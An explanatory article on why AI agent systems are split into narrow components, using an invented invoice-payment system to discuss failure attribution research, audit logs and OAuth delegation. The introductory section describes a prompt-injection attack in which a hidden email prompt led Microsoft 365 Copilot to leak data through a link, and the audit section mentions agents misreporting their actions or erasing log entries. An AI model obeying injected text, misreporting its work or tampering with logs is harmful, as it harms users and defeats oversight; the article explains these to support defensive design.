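# Why AI agent systems are split into specialised components: debugging, auditing, permissions and replacement

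## What it means to split an agent system into components

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool to carry it out and reading the result, until the task is done. A builder can give the whole job to one agent, with every tool and instruction it needs. Many builders instead divide the job among narrow components, mostly for ordinary engineering reasons. They expect faults to be easier to find, actions easier to audit, permissions easier to limit and parts easier to replace.

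### Agents, tools and context

A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it needs tools to act on anything. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* explains that a tool works through an existing application's API, the interface other programs use to call it. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search of a mailbox for the word "invoice". Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent does this one call at a time, with a search, some retrievals and a write to the disk.

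A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. This includes the builder's standing instructions (the prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the tools it can use and the results of tool calls so far. The model has nothing else to work from except what it learned in training. A context has a maximum size. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University, interviewed in IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough*, says that an agent's performance degrades as its input grows, and that the agent can start to forget things or fail at its task.

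### An invented example: paying supplier invoices

In this invented example, a company receives invoices by email, checks each one against the order it placed, and pays. In the split version of its system, three components do this work.

| Component | Job | Tools | Succeeds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Finds the invoice and extracts its details | Open emails; open documents | 98% of invoices |
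| Matcher | Compares the invoice with the order and prepares the bookkeeping | Query purchase orders; draft ledger entries | 95% |
| Payer | Pays the supplier | Release payments | 99% |

Each percentage covers only the invoices that reached the component without errors, so the overall success rate is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.92. About 8 invoices in 100 therefore go wrong somewhere. The alternative is a single general agent whose context holds all five tools and all the instructions. The example doesn't include a success rate for that agent because an invented number would not show whether it does better or worse.

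A component is any part of an agent system with its own narrow job. It doesn't have to be an agent. In an invoice system, the reader might be an agent, because it has to decide which attachments to open, while the payer could be twenty lines of ordinary code that release a payment when an approved ledger entry exists. Something also has to start the components and pass work between them. This can be an orchestrator, which is a component that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. For invoices, a short script would be enough, because the order of work never changes.

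Other tasks have no fixed order, and for these the orchestrator is usually an agent too. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes one such design. A lead agent plans the research from the user's question, then creates subagents that search at the same time. A subagent is an agent that an orchestrator starts for one part of a task, and it has its own context.

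A handoff is the passing of work and information from one component to another. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice and corrects the amount two messages later. The reader has access to the whole exchange, but the matcher receives only what the reader wrote down. If the reader wrote down the original amount, the matcher can't look up the correction because it has no email tool. A single agent would have both messages in its context, though it might still overlook the correction.

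A trace is the step-by-step record of a run. For one invoice, it would contain the email the reader opened, the details it extracted, the purchase-order query and its result, the draft entry and the payment call. A single agent also produces a trace, but it is one long sequence divided only by the boundaries between calls.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. IBM likens it to a new hire who is given background papers and finds among them a planted note with orders to send a stranger money. The comparison is nearly literal for an invoice system, since anyone who knows the company's address can send it a document. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. The attacker sent a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot for a harmless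 task such as a summary, Copilot followed the hidden instructions to look for sensitive information and put it in an innocent-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker.

A rule that an agent must ignore every instruction it comes across would stop this, but it would also stop much useful work. An agent has to learn how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. If it is summarising a bug report that depends on a second report, the user may well want it to read both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably establish where the text came from.

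### Context, authority and implementation

"Splitting" a system can mean three different things, and people often use the word without saying which they have done.

An agent system can be split by context, so that each component sees only part of the material. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* defines a multi-agent system as several model instances that have separate conversation contexts and are coordinated by code. Its example is a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) to the conversation, nearly all irrelevant to the fault. A subagent can instead read the order history in its own context and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

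Splitting an agent system may mean splitting authority, which is everything a component is technically able to do with its tools and credentials. A credential is a key or password that identifies the caller to another system. Authority depends on software and accounts, so a prompt does not change it. An agent told never to delete anything still has the authority to delete if it has a working delete tool. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect whom IBM quotes, says the same applies in sandboxes, the sealed environments in which many agents run, because an agent with delete access can make the wrong decision inside a sandbox as well as outside it.

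Designers may split the implementation, giving each component its own model, prompt and code. The document-reading component could run on a cheap model that is good with scanned documents, and the matching component on an expensive one.

Having one of these kinds of separation does not guarantee the others. Suppose the invoice company gives its three components separate contexts but has them all log in with one service account, so they share the same authority to read mail, write to the ledger and release payments. The diagram shows the reader component with two harmless tools. But if an attacker can make either tool send a request of the attacker's choosing, the payment system will accept it, because the reader and the payer use the same credential.

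Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes subagents that each run in their own context. The built-in ones inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. The general-purpose one also gets every tool available to subagents, so it has a clean context but loses little authority. The built-in subagent for searching code is more restricted because it lacks the tools that write and edit files. A subagent's name is a poor guide to what it can do. A sample definition on the same page, for a "code-reviewer", includes a tool that runs shell commands, which can change files unless a permission rule stops them.

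An agent's authority can also be restricted temporarily without adding a second agent. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the main conversation stays read-only while the agent gathers what it needs to propose a plan. The invoice company could similarly keep its single agent's payment tool locked until a matching ledger entry exists.

A builder could send the easy turns of one conversation to a cheaper model and the hard ones to a better model, with both models reading the same context and calling the same tools. Conversely, three components with separate contexts and credentials may all run on one model. They would then probably share its weaknesses, and a document that misleads the reader component may cause it to write a summary that misleads the matcher.

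A report that splitting made a system safer or easier to maintain is hard to use unless readers know what its builders split. Giving components separate contexts does not guarantee that permissions are tighter or that engineers can replace a component. Tighter permissions require changing what components are authorised to do, and replacement requires a boundary in the implementation.

### Two older ideas

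Both main ideas behind the practice come from the 1970s. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) divided a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The conventional division made each processing step a module: input, shifting, alphabetising and output. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores lines of text in memory. Both versions would work, but changing the storage format meant changing every module in the first and only one in the second. Parnas concluded that designers should begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and that beginning with a flowchart is almost always a mistake.

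The other idea comes from security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In one of their examples, an airline might let boarding staff print the passenger lists for their own flights but not let reservations staff do so. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes auditing easier, because investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

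The invoice system looks suspect by Parnas's standard, because its reader, matcher and payer are the steps of a flowchart. Whether it deserves the criticism depends on what the components pass to each other. If the reader passes on a short fixed record (supplier, invoice number, amount, order number), it hides the layout of every supplier's documents, and only the reader has to change when a supplier redesigns its invoices. If the reader forwards the raw text of the email, the matcher has to handle the layouts too, and the company is maintaining a boundary that hides nothing. Anthropic reaches a similar view from experience with agents. It says that planning, implementing and testing the same software feature share too much context to separate well, while parts with a clean interface between them separate easily.

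Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to the programs of 1975. A phone app has a fixed purpose, and a reviewer can inspect its code to see whether it needs the permissions it requests. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has only a request in ordinary language, which can change from one minute to the next, and the right permissions change with it. Narrow components are one way to address this. A component that makes payments has the same job every day, so somebody can write down in advance what it may do.

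### The case for splitting

Niranjan Balasubramanian, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, made the advocates' case to IBM, saying that dividing roles among agents "allows for effective debugging and analysis of failure modes". He ties this to modularity, the principle that complex systems work better when engineers build them from smaller, independent parts that each do one thing well. Vinitsky adds that N agents can finish a task N times as fast if it divides into parallel streams and the agents coordinate well. The work on a single invoice does not divide that way, because the matcher has to wait for the reader. A company with a thousand invoices could run many copies of either design in parallel.

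The debugging argument is older than language models. Parnas opens with a passage from a 1970 textbook by Gauthier and Pont, which promises that engineers will be able to trace errors to specific modules and so search less code. He complained that such promises usually came without any criterion for where to divide the system. Balasubramanian's remark also lacks a criterion, and it is an expert's judgement from an interview, unsupported by measurement. The claim is plausible when a component crashes, but less obviously right when a payment is for the wrong amount. The reader may have misread a figure and the matcher may have failed to catch the error, which came to light only after the payer had worked correctly.

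Anthropic advises teams to start with a single agent because every additional agent is another potential point of failure and another set of prompts to maintain. The software around a single agent can also log every tool call, block some of them, or run the same prompt on a different model. If the invoice company splits its system and finds that errors are easier to trace and payments harder to misdirect, it still has to work out which of those benefits came from splitting and which it could have had with one agent and five tools.

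## Finding the fault when a run fails

Suppose the invoice company discovers that it has paid a supplier £4,100 for an order worth £1,400. Nothing crashed, and the trace ends with a successful payment. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without an explicit error. Somebody now has to work back from the wrong payment to the component and step that caused it, which researchers call failure attribution.

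### Tracing one wrong payment

An engineer begins with the trace, which needs to record each component's inputs and outputs. The trace shows that the supplier invoiced £4,100 by mistake and corrected the figure two messages later. The reader opened both messages but passed on the original amount. The matcher looked up the purchase order, found a price of £1,400, and drafted a ledger entry for £4,100 anyway, with a note that the difference was probably freight. The payer released the amount in the ledger entry, as it should.

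The engineer is looking for the earliest step after which the run could no longer succeed. Her first guess is the reader's record, and she can test it by replaying the run from that point with one thing changed. She gives the matcher a record with £1,400 in it, and connects a dummy payment tool so that no money moves. If the run now ends with the right payment, correcting the reader's record was enough to prevent the failure. *Dittany* (2026) describes DoVer, a software tool that runs this kind of test. It checks competing explanations of a failure by intervening in the run and executing it again.

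One replay is weak evidence, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. The engineer should also run the original record through the matcher several times, say twenty. If the matcher catches the discrepancy eighteen times, the failure was partly bad luck, and a few lines of ordinary code that compare the two amounts would catch it every time. If the matcher never catches it, the matcher has a fault of its own and will let the next wrong figure through too.

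She then rewrites the reader's instructions so that it looks for later corrections, and tests it on stored email threads whose right answers she already knows. This test needs no ledger or payment system. She still has to run the whole system afterwards because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. For instance, the new reader might add a remark about the corrected amount, and the matcher might process the remark as a second invoice.

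Nearly all of this works on a single agent. The engineer can cut its trace after the emails, edit what the agent wrote, and let it continue. But a single agent may not write down the invoice amount before it drafts the ledger entry. Then she has no record to correct, and she can't easily tell whether the agent missed the second message or read it and ignored it.

### Which step was the cause?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave failure attribution a formal definition. They treat a run τ as a sequence of steps with one agent acting at each, and write Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Now take a mistake that agent i made at step t. Replace it with a correct action, keep every earlier step as it was, and let the later steps adjust. If this modified run, τ(i,t), succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error:

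Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

A run can contain several decisive errors, and under the definition the earliest one counts as the fault. In the invoice run, a correct action by either the reader or the matcher would have led to a payment of £1,400, so both made decisive errors. The reader's error is the fault because the reader acted before the matcher.

A different definition gives the opposite answer for the same trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the fault at the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable, meaning every feasible continuation from there fails. It also takes each component's job into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later is responsible for catching such errors, the run counts as recoverable until the verifier misses the error, so the fault is the verifier's. By that rule the matcher is at fault, because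 its job is to compare invoices with orders.

For handoffs, *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes an error to the instruction if the instruction already contained the error and the recipient carried it out without repairing it. It attributes the error to the recipient only if the recipient introduced it. If the reader's record is treated as the matcher's instruction, this rule puts the blame back on the reader.

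These definitions point to different repairs, and the company probably wants both. Fixing the reader deals with corrected invoices, while fixing the matcher protects against wrong amounts from any source. If the company blames each failure on a single component, which component looks unreliable will depend on the definition it uses.

Fault is harder to assign when an error passes through more components, because each of them had some chance to catch it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave a confident probability although its later stages had never checked whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantive evidence. The fault could lie with the stage that supplied thin evidence or with the stages that relied on it, depending on which stage was supposed to check, and often nobody has written that down.

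When no single correction would have rescued the run, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This requires a measure of partial failure, which is hard to define for a payment that is either right or wrong.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive also depends on whether the system is actually rerun. Zhang, Yin and colleagues imagine that later steps adjust correctly, whereas *ReCast* (2026) defines a decisive mistake by rerunning the system from the corrected step. If that rerun fails for a new reason, the original mistake no longer counts as decisive.

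People find these judgements difficult too. For LongRCA Bench, 22 computer science students annotated long failed runs. Pairs of students who independently annotated the same run agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but an automated method may still be right in some cases where it disagrees with such labels.

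### How often automated methods find it

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether a language model could find the fault. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for one task, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The tasks were questions that required work such as web research. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, nearly half an hour per failure.

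The researchers had GPT-4o read each log all at once, read it one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. GPT-4o was best at identifying the agent at fault when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% correct. It was best at locating the exact step when it read step by step, with 14.2% correct. Random guesses, averaged the same way, would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o located almost no steps correctly with any of the three methods.

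The results were more useful when combined across many runs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one responsible for the most failures. A company deciding which component to improve first can therefore tolerate many mistakes about which component caused a particular failure.

Another experiment bears on the claim that modules leave engineers with less to search. The researchers first asked the model which agent was responsible, then had it examine only that agent's steps. On Magentic-One, this raised the share of failures in which the model located the faulty step from 7.9% to 12.3%. The result is encouraging for splitting, but the gain amounts to two or three failures out of 58, and the two-stage method used about 70% more text than examining every agent's steps.

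Who&When's logs contain what the agents produced but not what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that, in at least 21% of its failures, a developer couldn't reliably locate the fault from outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failures whose traces include the inputs, prompts, tool logs and system design. An agent that could look things up in these full traces identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the exact step in 30.3%.

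Removing the inputs reduced those scores to 56% and 19%, and also removing the information about the system's design reduced them to 54% and 17%. Replay, which also let the method rerun the system and test its guesses, raised the share of steps it located by 3 percentage points, to 33.3%, and barely changed its score for components. In all these tests, the method had the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, the scores from full traces were 59.1% and 26.1%.

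Missing inputs matter more in a split system. A single agent's context is usually its previous context with the latest result added, so an engineer can reconstruct most of it from the log. In a split system, the orchestrator decides what each component receives. If the surrounding software doesn't save those inputs, the engineer can see that the matcher acted after the reader but not which version of the record the matcher received.

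TraceElephant also includes a single agent. SWE-Agent repairs faults in software, and Chen and colleagues divided its work by function (planning, orchestration and tool use) so that they could ask which function was responsible. With full traces, attribution was about as accurate as for the two multi-agent systems:

| System | Design | Failures | Component correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
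| SWE-Agent | Single agent | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |
| Captain-Agent | Team assembled for each task | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One | Fixed team with an orchestrator | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |

If separate agents made faults much easier to find, the gap would probably be larger. But the comparison is only suggestive. SWE-Agent worked on software repairs, while the other two answered research questions, and no task appears in both groups. The systems also have different numbers of components, which changes the chance of a lucky guess. With 44 failures, SWE-Agent's scores have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. A proper test would run a single agent and a split version of it on the same tasks with the same model, then compare how well people or programs traced the failures.

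Scores on Who&When have risen a good deal since 2025. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on successful runs and uses it to find unusual steps in failed ones, then passes the most unusual fifth, with neighbouring steps, to an existing attribution method. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) instead starts from the final result and follows handoffs and recurring figures or names back through the log. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it locates the faulty step in 46.2% of Who&When failures.

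| Test set | Average length | Result from | Agent or role correct | Exact step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 steps | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 22 steps | Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | 22 steps | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

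Some of the improvement comes from better models. Luo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 located 28.3% of the faulty steps in Who&When by reading each whole log at once. GPT-4o located about 10% with the same approach. Selecting and organising the evidence accounts for the rest of the improvement.

LongRCA Bench is harder. Its 1,140 failures come from coding, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks, and the typical run continued for another 48 steps after the original error. The score for identifying the role at fault is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would score 40.3%. Larger models helped the best method somewhat on a balanced sample of 200 runs. It located the faulty step in 30.0% of them with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, compared with 27.0% with the small model used for the main result.

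The work by Luo and colleagues suggests that splitting a task among agents makes the trace harder to follow, because it mixes different agents' steps together and repeats the same information in several versions, but that the handoffs also link related steps. When the researchers gave their method every step in detail instead of only the linked ones, its accuracy on Who&When fell from 44.6% to 39.1% with one model and from 46.7% to 42.4% with another. Handoff records are therefore worth having once a system is split. The experiment doesn't show that a split system's trace is easier to debug than a single agent's trace of the same task. The researchers also didn't check whether correcting the steps their method identified would make the runs succeed.

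### Faults that come from the split

Splitting a system into agents also creates faults that a single agent can't have, so finding faults is only part of the comparison. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known catalogue of multi-agent failures, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by closely reading 150 traces. They then had a language model label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Of the failures it labelled, 44.2% were problems of system design, 32.3% misalignment between agents, and 23.5% problems of checking the work.

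Many of the entries under the heading that accounts for 32.3% of failures don't need a second agent, so that figure isn't the share of failures due to splitting. The largest entry, at 13.2%, is an agent whose action doesn't match its own reasoning. The next table lists the individual shares, which also appear in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), with a judgement about each. It includes disobeying a role, which Cemri and colleagues count under system design.

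| Failure | Share | Could a single agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information from another agent | 0.8% | No |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| Acting outside an assigned role | 1.5% | Hardly, since it has the whole job |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes, if the user could have answered |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Yes |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Yes |
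| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Yes |

On this reading, about 4% of the labelled failures could only have happened in a split system. Counting every failure to ask for clarification would raise the share to 11%.

In one case of withheld information, an agent that operated a phone app learned what form the username had to take but didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervising agent kept supplying usernames in the wrong form, and the login failed. A single agent would have had the documentation and the credentials in one context. Some faults of this sort are easy to fix. Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate of ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, by 9.4% with better role specifications.

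The true share may be higher than 4%, because the labels describe what went wrong on the surface. In the invoice run, a labeller would probably record that the matcher checked the amount badly, not that it lacked the supplier's second message, which is a handoff loss. Orchestrators can also cause failures. Chen and colleagues attributed between 18% and 29% of failures to orchestrators and planners, through mistakes such as dividing the task badly or choosing the wrong agent. A single agent can also plan badly, but it has no other agents to choose between.

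Splitting may also remove some faults. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) claims that losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps all depend on a shared process, and don't arise when each agent has its own context. This seems too strong, since an agent with its own context can still run the same search twice. If splitting did prevent repeated steps, the benefit could be substantial, because they alone make up 15.7% of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' data.

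### Testing the repair

The case for splitting is stronger after someone has found the fault. Suppose the company wants to improve its weakest component, the matcher, from 95% to 99%. The whole system's success rate would rise from 92.2% to 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 96.0%. Before switching to the new matcher, the company wants evidence that it is better.

A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and to require an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of runs needed for each version is then roughly

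n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.

For the matcher alone, the rates are 0.95 and 0.99, and n is about 280. For the whole system, they are 0.922 and 0.960, and n is about 570. The improvement is almost the same size, but failures of the reader and the payer nearly double the random variation in the whole-system test. Each run of the whole system also involves three components, so comparing two versions takes about 3,400 component runs, compared with about 560 when the company tests the matcher alone.

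The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If half the test invoices come from one supplier, the matcher may get them all right or all wrong, and 280 runs will provide much less information than 280 independent ones would. The 96.0% figure also assumes that the payer succeeds as often on the invoices that only the new matcher gets right as it does on the others. Invoices that the old matcher got wrong may be unusual in ways that make the payer fail too.

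The test inputs also have to be realistic. An engineer who types out sample records will probably make them cleaner than the ones the reader produces, so a matcher that gets 99% of them right may do worse in real runs. Records saved from real runs make better tests. Some of them should contain the reader's mistakes, and the matcher should get a separate score for how often it catches those mistakes, because the 95% and 99% figures don't cover such records.

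A builder can get much of this with a single agent. The builder could require the agent to save the supplier, invoice number, amount and order number through a tool call before it can look up an order. The engineer would then have a record to inspect and a point to replay from. She could save the agent's context at that point for several hundred invoices, then compare two sets of instructions for the matching stage with the same 280 runs each.

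But those instructions sit in the same context as the instructions for reading emails and releasing payments. A new paragraph about freight charges could change how the agent reads an invoice, and the saved contexts wouldn't reveal the change because they were recorded under the old instructions. The company would have to test the reading stage again. In the split system, the reader never sees the matcher's instructions, so the reader's earlier test results still hold. Separate contexts add this advantage to a good trace, but only if the handoff is narrow. If the reader forwards whole email threads instead of a short record, a realistic test of the matcher needs whole threads too.

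## Recording who did what and on whose authority

The engineer who traced the £4,100 payment worked for the company, knew how its system fitted together and could replay the run until she was satisfied. Suppose an external auditor picks out the same payment six months later. He wants to know who approved it and whether that person had the authority, and he can't rely on the company's word alone.

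The trace an engineer uses for debugging may not be enough for an auditor. The engineer can work around a gap, but the auditor needs an audit trail, a complete record from which an outsider can establish who did what, when and on whose authority. The auditor also needs some way to detect later changes to that record. An auditor may also object to a run in which an engineer would find no fault, because a system can work exactly as designed and still make a payment that nobody had the authority to approve.

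### One payment in two logs

Suppose Maya Collins, an accounts clerk, started the run. At 9:10 she told the system to pay the day's invoices if they matched their orders and came to no more than £5,000 each. The company had set the system up in a hurry, so every component logs in with her username and password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, describes the sharing of employees' credentials with agents as a common pattern. The company's log for the payment looks like this:

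| Time | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9:14:05 | m.collins | Opened two emails from the supplier |
| 9:14:31 | m.collins | Queried the purchase order (£1,400) |
| 9:14:40 | m.collins | Drafted a ledger entry for £4,100 |
| 9:14:52 | m.collins | Released £4,100 |

The auditor could reasonably conclude that Maya read the supplier's correction, saw the price on the order and paid the wrong amount anyway. Maya says she was in a meeting, and nothing in the log confirms or disproves this. She could also now blame the system for a payment she did make. NIST warns that agents running under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, the property that prevents people from credibly denying their own actions.

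If each component has its own identity, the log can look like this instead:

| Time | Component | Acting for | Action | Rule that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:14:05 | Reader | M. Collins | Opened two emails | May read the invoice mailbox |
| 9:14:31 | Matcher | M. Collins | Queried the purchase order (£1,400) | May query orders |
| 9:14:40 | Matcher | M. Collins | Drafted a ledger entry for £4,100 | May draft entries up to £5,000 |
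| 9:14:52 | Payer | M. Collins | Released £4,100 | Amount equals the ledger entry |

The auditor can now see that Maya took none of these steps herself. If the log also contains her 9:10 instruction, he can see that the payment went beyond it, because she had approved only invoices that matched their orders. No rule in the last column checks for a match, so he faults the company's controls rather than Maya.

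*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an "attribution gap", in which calls carry a valid credential but nobody can trace them to a task a person authorised. It cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The paper suggests that accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments if the survey is representative. That probably overstates the problem, since an organisation that could trace its agents everywhere except in one old system would also fall outside the 28%.

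### What an entry should contain

The auditor will care most about the entry for the ledger draft, because the draft turned a wrong figure into an instruction to pay. A useful record of the draft would contain the following.

| Field | Content for the ledger draft |
|---|---|
| Component and run | Matcher, with the run's reference number |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, and version 14 of the matcher's prompt |
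| Input | Reader's record (£4,100); purchase order (£1,400) |
| Authorising person | M. Collins, with her 9:10 instruction |
| Tool call | Draft a ledger entry for £4,100, with a note about freight |
| Permission decision | Allowed, under the £5,000 drafting rule |
| Result | Ledger entry created, with its number |

The version numbers matter because the company may have rewritten the matcher's prompt several times in six months. An auditor who tested the current matcher could find that it catches every discrepancy and wrongly conclude that somebody overrode it in the spring.

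Surapani and colleagues list most of these fields and add links from each output to the material it came from. These links would connect the £4,100 in the ledger to the reader's record, and that record to the supplier's first email. They also take more resources to store and search than any other part of the log.

A log this detailed is itself a security risk. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that Google's security framework treats logs as a target for attackers, since they can contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls. The invoice company's log would hold suppliers' bank details. The company could keep the documents in a restricted store and put only a hash of each one in the log. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. The auditor could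 then request a document and check its hash against the log to confirm that it was the one the matcher used.

### Recording at the tool call

The company could easily have each component write its own account of what it did, but that account could be wrong because it is just more output from the model. The matcher might write that it had checked the price when it had never run the query. An agent that retried a payment after a timeout might report one payment when the bank had made two, and an agent manipulated by a prompt injection might leave the payment out.

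Keeping the record in the software between the components and their tools is safer, because every call has to pass through that software, whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards. The same software can check permissions, so the log can include the calls it refused. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt can't do this job, because a model will probably obey its prompt but might not, and even when it does, there is no evidence that anyone checked a rule.

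The components must not be able to edit the record. An agent with a general-purpose shell tool and write access to the log could erase evidence of its own actions. Chaining the entries makes tampering detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so someone who changed an amount from £4,100 to £1,400 would also have to recompute the hash in every later entry. The company could still do that, because it controls the log. If it sends the latest hash to the auditor every evening, it can no longer rewrite entries from earlier days without the auditor noticing.

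Chaining protects the entries that exist, but it can't show that the company logged everything. To check that, the auditor has to compare the log with a record from somewhere else, such as the bank statement. If the statement lists a payment that the log doesn't, some route to the payment system bypasses the logging software.

### Following authority from Maya to the payer

The second log has a column headed "Acting for". The payment system needs a trustworthy way to fill it in, since any component could claim to act for Maya. OAuth, the standard behind "Log in with Google" buttons, provides part of the answer. A program using OAuth presents a token with each request instead of a password. The token is usually a piece of signed data that states who issued it and what its holder may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (the internet standard RFC 8693), specify how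 a program can trade one token for another. In the invoice system, a short script runs the components in order, and the exchanges could go like this:

1. Maya logs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token that names her. Its scope, which is the list of permitted operations, covers reading mail, querying orders, drafting entries and releasing payments.
2. When the ledger entry is ready, the script sends the server Maya's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It asks for a token that covers only releasing payments. The server issues one that names Maya as the person represented and the script as the actor.
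3. The script passes this token to the payer, which makes an exchange of its own. The new token still names Maya, but the payer is now the current actor and the script is an earlier one. It works only at the payment system and expires after a minute.
4. The payer presents the token with its payment request, and the payment system copies the names into its log.

Leaving out the expiry time and the issuer, the contents of the last token would look roughly like this, with "sub" for the subject, "aud" for the system that should accept the token and "act" for the actor:

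```
{
  "sub": "m.collins",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "release-payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payer",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-script" }
  }
}
```

The most deeply nested actor is the earliest, so the auditor can read the chain from the inside out. But the standard also allows impersonation, and the company could configure its server to use that instead. The token would then name only Maya, so the payment system couldn't distinguish the payer from her, and the log would be no better than the one with the shared password.

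The standard allows the scope to narrow at each exchange but doesn't require it, so Surapani and colleagues give OAuth their lowest rating for ensuring that each step passes on no more authority than it received. Some newer designs guarantee this. For instance, a component that holds a Biscuit token can add restrictions before passing it on but can't remove any.

Jones and colleagues forbid the payment system to consider earlier actors in the chain when it decides whether to allow a request, so the nested names help the auditor afterwards but don't prevent anything at the time. An exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if Maya cancelled the run just after the payer obtained its token, that token might still work until it expired, unless the company had built a way to revoke it.

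The token also doesn't include the requirement that the invoice match its order. Its scope is "release-payments", which is much broader than what Maya asked for. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details such as an amount and an order number, but somebody still has to translate Maya's sentence into those details correctly.

The draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. When a company buys components from several suppliers, an auditor might therefore have to reconcile several descriptions of the same delegation chain.

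### What separate identities add

A single agent can have all of this too. The company could give its one invoice agent its own identity, issue it a token that names Maya as the subject, and record every call at the tools. The auditor would see the same four actions, with "invoice agent" on each line, and could still tell from the tool names which line was the email and which was the payment. Most of the improvement between the two logs therefore comes from no longer using Maya's password, which doesn't require splitting the agent.

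Separate identities can help reveal that an attacker has taken control of an agent. A payment request from the reader is suspicious whatever its amount, because the reader's job never includes paying, but the same request from a single agent that does both jobs looks like ordinary work. Enterprise Security Tech reports that official guidance on agents describes how a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit log.

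Auditors also like to see that whoever prepares a payment isn't the one who releases it. With separate identities, the log records that the matcher prepared the £4,100 payment and the payer released it. Two employees would usually provide a better check, though, since the second might query the amount. The payer only confirmed that the payment equalled the ledger entry, so its separate identity didn't protect the company from the matcher's mistake.

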